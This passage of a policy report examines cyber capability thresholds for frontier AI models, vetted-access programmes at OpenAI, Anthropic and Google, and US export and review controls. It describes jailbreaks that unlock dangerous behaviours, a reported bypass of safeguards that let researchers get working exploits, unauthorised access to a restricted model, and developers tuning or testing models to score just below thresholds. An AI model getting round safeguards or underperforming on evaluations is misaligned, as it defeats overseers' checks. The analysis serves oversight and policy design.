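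| Google: Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A documented safety argument before outside release, and stronger protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the voluntary policy; tiers for cyber offence in the compliance framework | Mitigations described in the compliance framework |

OpenAI had to apply its top threshold, Critical, in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Applying the threshold when Critical capability can't be ruled out is sensible, because a model may fail a test only because the testers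 didn't draw out its full ability. This also means a Critical rating doesn't prove that a model has the abilities in the definition.

Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment, so that it can act early. But Google doesn't publish a number for "severe scale" or for how much help from a model is sufficient, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had failed to notice a model reaching the threshold.

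The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyber risk, even though Mythos Preview became famous for its hacking. Anthropic's compliance framework does cover cyber risk, as the company explained when it published the framework for California's law. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests from the voluntary policy in 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and its best tests kept changing. That is a fair objection to fixed scores, but it doesn't explain why the policy has no cyber threshold, since a threshold can describe an ability without fixing the test, as the weapons thresholds do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, lists offensive cyber operations among four risks that developers should have to test for.

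### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the developer of a model with "high-impact capabilities" must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. CMS notes that the Act's recitals specifically mention offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk.

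Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show compliance. Signatories must always assess cyber offence, the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for newcomers. They must finish the assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

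Neither the Act nor the code contains a score for cyber capability. Whether a developer must make an assessment depends mostly on compute, and much of what happens next depends on risk tiers the developer defines itself, including at least one beyond its models' current abilities. This is flexible, but the Commission has to judge whether each company's tiers are reasonable.

These rules also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The $5 million breach in the earlier example is only 0.5% of that amount. A model could help thieves rob many mid-sized banks without any single theft coming near $1 billion.

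### Capability and permission

A model's capability is what it can do without restrictions, when testers elicit its best performance. Product names make it easy to confuse capability with permission, which is what the developer lets a particular user do with the model.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI began offering to selected defenders in May 2026, sounds like a better hacker than GPT-5.5. But in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company described it as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI demonstrated the difference with the React flaw:

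- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions.
- GPT-5.5 with access for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not attack a live address.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on live targets, tried it on the test server and took the server over.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. The public can use Fable, whose safeguards block many cyber tasks, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to measure what the public can do with it. Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, also runs on Mythos 5.1, so every enterprise customer can use a high-capability model to scan code.

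A rule based only on capability would treat Fable and Mythos alike, either keeping Fable from the public or letting everyone use Mythos. A rule based only on permission would treat Fable as an ordinary product, even though anyone who stole its parameters would have Mythos. Users can also get around safeguards with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks unblock one minor behaviour and others a wide range of dangerous ones. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed scale for their severity, and has published a draft of one.

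Regulators should base a developer's duties on what its model can do, and base permission to use those capabilities on the user and the task. A company with a high-capability model should have to test it thoroughly, protect its weights and monitor its use, even if the public version refuses every request for an exploit. A bank could be allowed to test exploits on its own servers but not on anyone else's. This division fails for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards, so everyone effectively has permission to do whatever the model can do.

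### Hard cases

Suppose a weak model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts, because 0.9³² is 0.034. A vendor then adds software that detects a failed step and has the model retry it once. If the two tries are independent, each step now succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack 72% of the time, although the model hasn't changed. Google tries to allow for this by testing its models with suitable added software, but a developer can't foresee every agent that others will build. The vendor should have to test its own agent as well, but the developers' frameworks don't require that.

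A model might fail every attempt with 10 million tokens and succeed half the time with 100 million, so a capability threshold needs to state a budget. METR suggests comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of human experts. If an expert charges $150 an hour, the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones would cost $3,000, and testers could spend up to that much on each attempt. A government's hackers could spend far more. If the success rate is still rising when testers reach their budget, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI treats any one-off capability test this way.

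Someone could also train a small model only to exploit web browsers. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, training would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. If the model solved 95% of browser tasks and nothing else, it would average only 24% across four equally weighted fields. A benchmark rule should therefore use the best result in any dangerous field, not just the average. Even then, EU law might not cover the model, because the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. An attacker could use it for the browser exploit and a general model for the rest of the attack.

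If lawmakers define high capability relative to the "state of the art", the definition never needs updating, but models fall below the line without becoming any less dangerous. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 cyber tasks. A bank can't conclude that its servers are safe from Kimi K3 because other models are much better.

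There is still a case for considering which other models are available, because if criminals can already download an equally capable model, restricting another may mostly inconvenience defenders. Google may judge that its own release adds little risk if other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. But every developer could then justify a release by pointing to its least careful competitor. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is small. It also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed. An absolute threshold with regular reviews seems safer than a relative one. Regulators could relax limits on access once an ability is freely available, but keep the duties to test and report.

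### Publishing the threshold or keeping it secret

The US government keeps its threshold for covered frontier models classified, while OpenAI and Google publish theirs. Publishing a threshold lets developers plan and lets outsiders check whether a company applied it honestly. When OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra, anyone could read the definition of Critical and dispute the judgement. The definition leaves much room for dispute because OpenAI gives no figures for "many" critical systems or for how "hardened" they must be.

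Secrecy also has advantages. A developer that knows the exact passing score can tune a model to score just below it, or test the model under conditions that make it look weaker. If AISI published the layout of a range, the solution could end up in training data, and later scores would partly measure memorization. Some tests may rely on unpatched vulnerabilities, and publishing a government's threshold might reveal what its own hackers can do.

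Most of these reasons justify keeping the test tasks secret, but not the definition of high capability. A government could publish the abilities that count, the type of test, the budget and the required success rate without publishing the tasks. Developers could still aim just below the published rate, but that would be harder without knowing the tasks, and testers could classify a model that scores slightly below the rate as high-capability. A developer that disputed the result would need an independent reviewer with clearance to examine the secret tasks.

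## How companies decide who may use their strongest models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reserve some models, or looser safeguards, for users they have vetted. Each company writes its own rules about whom to trust, although the US government takes part in some decisions.

### Seven steps

Suppose the bank's in-house testers want to use one of these models to attack a copy of the payment system. The developer has several things to check, and some of the checks continue after it approves the bank.

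| Step | What the developer needs to know | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Does this kind of applicant do defensive work that needs the model? | Access spreads to people who gain little from it but could misuse or lose it |
| Proof of identity | Is this really the bank? | A thief applies in the bank's name |
| Proof of authority | May the bank test these systems? | A genuine tester attacks a stranger's server |
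| Permitted uses | Which tasks does the approval cover, and for whom? | A team approved to analyse malware writes some, or resells its access |
| Account security | Can only approved people sign in? | An intruder steals a login and gets its permissions |
| Monitoring | Does the actual use match the application? | An applicant who lied goes unnoticed |
| Withdrawal | Can the developer end access quickly? | A known abuser or a former employee keeps using the model |

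An identity check alone isn't enough to decide who may use a model, because a thief can hold a genuine passport. A good reputation doesn't prove that a user has permission to test a particular system either, and a respected testing firm can still break the law by attacking a server without the owner's consent.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, its range of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August, called Blue and Red. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and what a tier unlocks now depends on the model:

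| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with full safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Separate approval within Red | Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

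GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every run, therefore keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users. Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval can get fewer refusals on some slightly older models, including GPT-6 Astra.

In August, OpenAI compared the tiers by measuring how often models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, complied with 95.0%. These figures don't show how often the attacks would succeed. Blue made almost no difference because it removes the filters around the model but doesn't change the training that leads the model to refuse. The requests also went well beyond the work OpenAI recommends Blue for, so the test doesn't show how useful Blue is for tasks like analysing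 malware or investigating a break-in.

When reviewing an application, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A paid contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator has to enable access for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the permissive setting is off until the user turns it on, so an analyst at the bank who normally writes reports wouldn't use it by accident.

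Cost can also prevent defenders from using the strongest models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and verification programme

Anthropic first chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

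In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access.

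A mid-sized bank could hardly meet that standard, though it benefits when the makers of its software do. Ordinary security teams had the Cyber Verification Program, which until October loosened safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

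| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing and exploit development | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with authorisation |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
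| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos but differ in what it will do for the user. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage and election interference.

The bank's testers would need Red Team Access, which requires evidence of a real testing team:

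- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size
- proof of the bank's security programme, such as a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- professional certificates, published work or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed

If the bank qualifies only for Defense Access, it can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application.

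Anthropic says Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that Red Team Access blocks work they need to do. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Organisations can therefore hold the same permission for different reasons, and some older members may have more access than they would qualify for as new applicants.

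### Google's Fairwind Program

In July 2026 Google restricted a new cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. It hadn't published its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google has been somewhat clearer about the Fairwind Program, launched on 2 September, which gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners.

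According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners receive Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which they can run inside CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes flaws in code. Organisations apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account, and Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access to the model only to their own security, incident response or testing teams. They must track what those employees do with it, and can't share or resell it. Google doesn't describe separate tiers or say what would disqualify an applicant.

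### Proving authority over a system

The developers can check identity against documents and registers, but they largely have to trust users who say they are authorized to test a system. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that each test has approval, and OpenAI relies partly on legal attestations. When a tester tells the model "this is our server", the model usually can't verify the claim.

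Before its model attacks a live address, a developer could require technical proof that the customer controls it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site, which only someone in control of the site can do, and a developer could require the same. Anthropic already does something similar when a customer links a cloud account, where an administrator has to run a command. But that shows only who controls the account using the model, not who owns the systems the model will attack.

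An intruder who has taken over the bank's web server could also place the file, so the file doesn't prove that the bank has authorized the test. A stronger check would combine the file with a signed approval from a named person at the bank, listing the addresses and dates of the test. The developer could then block attacks on any other address. This would inconvenience testers who discover a forgotten server halfway through, but it would also stop them from attacking a server that might belong to someone else.

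### Products built on restricted models

The bank bought its security agent from a vendor, so it may never deal with the developer. Most approvals don't cover this arrangement. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak customers use their access to serve outsiders, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate partner programme for vendors.

The reasoning behind Anthropic's rules appears in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). People who can write to a model directly can try to steer it towards harm, while people who receive only a finished patch or alert have far less opportunity. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of offering:

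- In a managed service, the vendor's staff use the model and send customers finished work that they have reviewed. Vendors can apply to offer this.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Vendors can apply at the Defense Access level if they retain data.
- An unconstrained product is anything else that customers use, such as a tool that accepts their prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet take applications for these.

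To get looser safeguards for the bank's agent, the vendor would probably have to offer a constrained product. The bank might then be unable to write standing instructions for the agent, if Anthropic counted that as directing the model.

The rule also conflicts with the bank's need for a decision record, because it bars customers, including the bank, from seeing the model's raw output. The vendor could store an encrypted copy and open it only for an approved auditor. Anthropic would have to agree, and the bank should settle this before buying the product, since the bank may need the record within hours of an incident.

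### How banks check their own customers

Banks have long had to decide whom to trust with services that criminals also want. Anti-money-laundering laws require them to check who their customers are, and most countries base these laws on standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body.

| Bank's duty | What it involves | Nearest practice at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | Verify who the customer is and why they want the account | Identity or business verification and a description of the work |
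| Beneficial ownership | Find the people who ultimately own or control a company | Not on Anthropic's or OpenAI's published lists of what applicants provide |
| Enhanced checks | Examine riskier customers more closely, such as senior politicians | More evidence for higher tiers |
| Continuing monitoring | Compare transactions with what the bank knows about the customer | Stored records of use, automated flags and human review |
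| Suspicious activity reports | Tell a government unit, generally without alerting the customer | No general duty to report a suspicious user |

The developers come closest to banks on the first of these duties. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names Persona, an outside company, as its verification partner. Individuals applying to the cyber programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number.

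Those details don't show who controls a company. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a testing firm indirectly owns 30% of the firm. Many countries would count that person as a beneficial owner, since the usual threshold is about 25%. A criminal group could buy a small testing firm with certified staff and a clean record. Background checks might uncover the new owner, but developers could simply ask for the owners' names and require firms to report changes.

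Monitoring could in principle work better for AI than for banking, because a developer can read the whole request and the model's answer, while a bank sees a payment of $9,000 but not its true purpose. The content can still be ambiguous, as with a request for an exploit. Customers also have good reasons not to let a developer store details of their weak points. Anthropic requires data retention by default but makes exceptions, and it plans to let some organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Testers have bypassed safeguards on frontier models, so developers need to monitor even the users whose requests the model is supposed to refuse.

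Once a model has written a working exploit, closing the user's account doesn't retrieve it, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze stolen money before it leaves. AI companies therefore have to rely more than banks do on checks before granting access.

Strict checks can also exclude honest customers, as banking shows. If a customer brings in little money and a mistake could lead to a large fine, the bank's safest choice is to refuse them. Partly for this reason, banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries, including many that had done nothing wrong. An AI developer has a similar incentive, because it loses one subscription by turning away an honest researcher but could get bad publicity for approving a thief.

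### What companies leave out of their own rules

Anthropic publishes more about its criteria than the other two companies. It requires a small testing firm to have at least a year's registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic also lists general reasons why it might refuse an organisation, including the nature of the organisation's business, the risk that a government could compel access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI's published factors are much broader, so applicants would find it harder to predict its decision.

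None of the three companies promises to tell a refused applicant the specific reason. By contrast, an EU bank that refuses a consumer a basic payment account must normally give the reason in writing and explain how to complain, unless doing so would undermine security or money-laundering controls. A similar rule could work for access to AI models. An honest applicant could act on a message such as "We could not confirm your registration number", while a criminal would learn very little from it. The developer could still withhold the signals it uses to detect forged documents.

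In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic used to offer an appeal form, but it now tells refused applicants that they can apply again after seven days. That helps a firm that sent the wrong document, but not one refused because of its country or customers. Reapplying also doesn't require anyone to check whether the first decision was wrong.

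A developer that screens applicants could easily refuse more honest people than criminals. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 are criminals. If the developer's checks stop 90% of the criminals and wrongly reject 3% of everyone else, it will refuse 45 criminals and about 299 honest applicants, and let in five criminals. About 87% of the refusals will be mistakes, which is a good reason to have someone other than the original reviewer look at disputed ones.

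Withdrawing access can do more harm than refusing it, because the bank may have come to depend on the model. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs to act fast against a hijacked account, but a mistaken suspension could leave a bank without its best tool during an attack. The developer could suspend the risky functions at once, leave the defensive ones running and review the case the same day. The bank should still have a way to work without the model.

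Nobody outside a developer routinely checks whether it applies these rules evenly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the power this gives the companies over who can compete in security. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security products, so a refused applicant may be a rival. Published accounts contain no evidence that either has used its programme against a competitor, but outsiders have no good way to find out. An auditor could sample approvals and refusals and check whether similar applicants got the same answer.

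The companies also have no common duty to share reports of misuse. If Anthropic removes a user for attacking a hospital, that person can apply to OpenAI the next day. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share some information about threats, but the agreement doesn't require them to report every dangerous user. With a shared blacklist, one company's mistake could shut someone out everywhere. Each developer should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate and let the person respond, unless the danger is immediate.

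### Four hard cases

An independent researcher without an employer can get Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access, but can't apply for either company's offensive tier. Google's programme is for organisations. The researcher can therefore use a model to check whether a flaw is real, but the model may refuse to help develop a full exploit to convince a sceptical software maker. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but there is no way to apply for one. A university or a national cybersecurity agency could sponsor such researchers and supervise their work. This would open access to skilled people who don't belong to an organisation, and give the model's developer an institution to contact if something went wrong.

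A software firm in a country not allied with the United States may be honest, and its customers may include hospitals in allied countries, but its government might be able to force it to hand over access. Better identity checks wouldn't reduce that risk. A managed service might, because the firm would receive reviewed patches without being able to use the model. However, the developer may not get to make this choice. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

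Contractors of an approved partner don't automatically inherit its access. Anthropic wants an outside testing firm to apply for its own access, and organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access can add only members of the team they named. The separate application is worthwhile because a contractor may use its own laptops and work for other clients whose systems the partner has no right to test. The partner also can't easily tell when one of the contractor's employees changes jobs.

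The last case is an approved user whose account is stolen. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to use a physical security key, which works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. OpenAI says the account-security setting these users must turn on also disables passwords and recovery by email or text message. But its support staff can't restore the account of a user who loses every key and recovery code. Keeping a spare key outside the office reduces this risk.

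A security key doesn't help much if malware takes over a computer after its owner has signed in, so Anthropic also requires Red Team users to work on devices their organisation controls and to limit outgoing network connections. OpenAI accepts programmatic requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

Software often signs in with an API key, a secret code that works without a person present. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access customers use such keys if they replace them every seven days, and will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. At that speed, a thief using a similar model without safeguards could finish ten attacks in a row before a stolen key expired, and many more by running them in parallel. Credentials that last minutes or hours would reduce this risk.

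### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

The best-documented report of outsiders reaching a restricted model concerns Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that members of a private online forum had gained access on the day the model was announced. The Next Web reports that they apparently guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in, and Fortune (2026) reports that they also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

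The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The demonstration makes it hard to doubt that the group had access, but the account of how the group got in comes from Bloomberg's source.

If that account is right, careful selection of Glasswing's partners could not have prevented the breach, because the group came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks for purposes other than cybersecurity, so monitoring only for attacks might not have flagged its requests. Anthropic would have been more likely to notice the group by comparing the model's users with its list of approved people.

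## How governments have controlled access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely chose for themselves who could use their most capable models. That month the US government announced a review of new models before release, ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign users, and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. These steps rest on different legal powers, so a company's remedies against one may not apply to another.

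### Review, licence and export control

In a voluntary review, a developer agrees to let officials test its model and can stop cooperating without breaking the law. But if officials ask it to wait, it can't appeal, because the request isn't a formal decision.

Licensing makes an activity, such as running a bank, unlawful without permission. An executive order alone can't impose licensing on private companies. Export control is a kind of licensing that Congress has already authorised, but it covers only sending certain goods, software and technology abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals.

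| | Voluntary review | Licensing | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The company's agreement | A statute that requires permission | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations |
| Trigger | The company offers its model | The company plans a regulated activity, such as releasing a model | The company plans to transfer a controlled item abroad or to a foreign person |
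| Remedy for the company | Refuse or withdraw | Appeal, as the statute provides | Apply for a licence; court review is narrow |

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which gave officials 60 days to create a process with four parts:

1. Security officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities.
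2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

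The 30 days come before the release to partners, not to the public. A developer could hand over a model on 1 March and give partners access on 31 March, with no date set for anyone else. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits the early phase, so a model could in theory stay restricted to partners indefinitely. Officials reportedly planned a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days to calm the industry.

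The order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency, to help critical infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples include community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. A small bank might therefore get access, but it couldn't sue under the order if officials left it out, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights.

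Under a disclaimer in section 3(c) that later became controversial, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer only stops officials from using section 3 as the source of a licensing power, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws. An export control order against a developer is therefore formally compatible with the disclaimer, even if the order defeats the disclaimer's purpose.

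The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tested frontier models, though it gives a consulting role to the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In May the department had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI then had to take its announcement down while the White House worked out the order, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

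The NSA has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign networks. A month with an unreleased model could help it find flaws to exploit as well as flaws to fix. The order leaves any limits on such use to the later framework. The Congressional Research Service is concerned that holding sensitive details about models and threats would make federal systems a target.

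### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for certain transactions. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices.

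Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users on short notice. A billing address doesn't reveal a customer's citizenship, and a company with one subscription may have staff from several countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't target.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that let them find zero-days and write working exploits. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and said other models shared them. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without the technical details.

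The letter relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

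Both grounds assume that a model is something export law covers. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a jet engine clearly fits, but the letter doesn't identify the item that Fable or Mythos is necessary for. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only weights.

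The government could plausibly argue that a model able to write exploits contains the information needed to produce them. But this supports controlling what the model writes rather than access to it, because a lawyer in Toronto who uses Fable to summarise a contract receives none of that information.

The government's bigger problem is whether remote access is an "export". Foreign customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, but never received the models' parameters. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if the provider didn't transfer the technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that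 power.

A defender of the order could reply that legislators sometimes confirm a power that already exists, and that the old opinions concerned programs that couldn't generate a new attack on request. Still, cloud companies have built their businesses on those opinions for more than a decade, and BIS had left them on its website. If BIS can drop them by private letter, no American cloud provider can rely on its published advice.

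The military-intelligence ground better fits the government's concern about foreign spies, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give BIS a factual basis for that concern. But the regulation targets listed countries, and the letter went further, covering Canadian programmers as well as Russian officers.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5, the public model, restricted. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Commerce had then given permission to reactivate both. If the bank's security agent had run on Fable 5, the bank would have lost access to the model for nearly three weeks and been unable to find out why.

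Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order, though Anthropic itself didn't. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company as an American legal software firm with Canadian developers. According to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), Legion filed the case in Washington on 23 June, asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Legion said it couldn't recover the competitive position it would lose during a suspension.

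Commerce probably made most of Legion's requests moot when it lifted the controls, since a court can't suspend an order that no longer applies. Legion could argue that the government may impose similar controls again, which sometimes allows a case to continue. Even then, the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so Legion would have to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion does claim that they exceeded their powers. No court appears to have ruled on that question by early December 2026, so BIS's claim that it can control remote access to a model remains untested.

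### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemptions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it was limiting the preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed.

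No published order bound OpenAI during those 12 days, and officials hadn't finished the framework the executive order called for. OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step while it worked with the officials on a repeatable process.

The government's role soon appeared to grow. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House said participation was voluntary. The report relied on two unnamed sources, but it is consistent with what OpenAI had said about sharing its partners' names. If the report is right, officials went further than the executive order, under which they and the developer choose partners together, and a bank could pass all of a developer's checks and still not get the model.

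Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies at the White House on 4 August and did not publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who described it for Axios' *Scoop*:

- It covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither condition.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
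- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have only limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

The limit on employees addresses a gap in rules about public release, which don't cover what a company does with a model beforehand. An unreleased model was involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the limit would start late, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and a developer's staff may have used a model for months by then.

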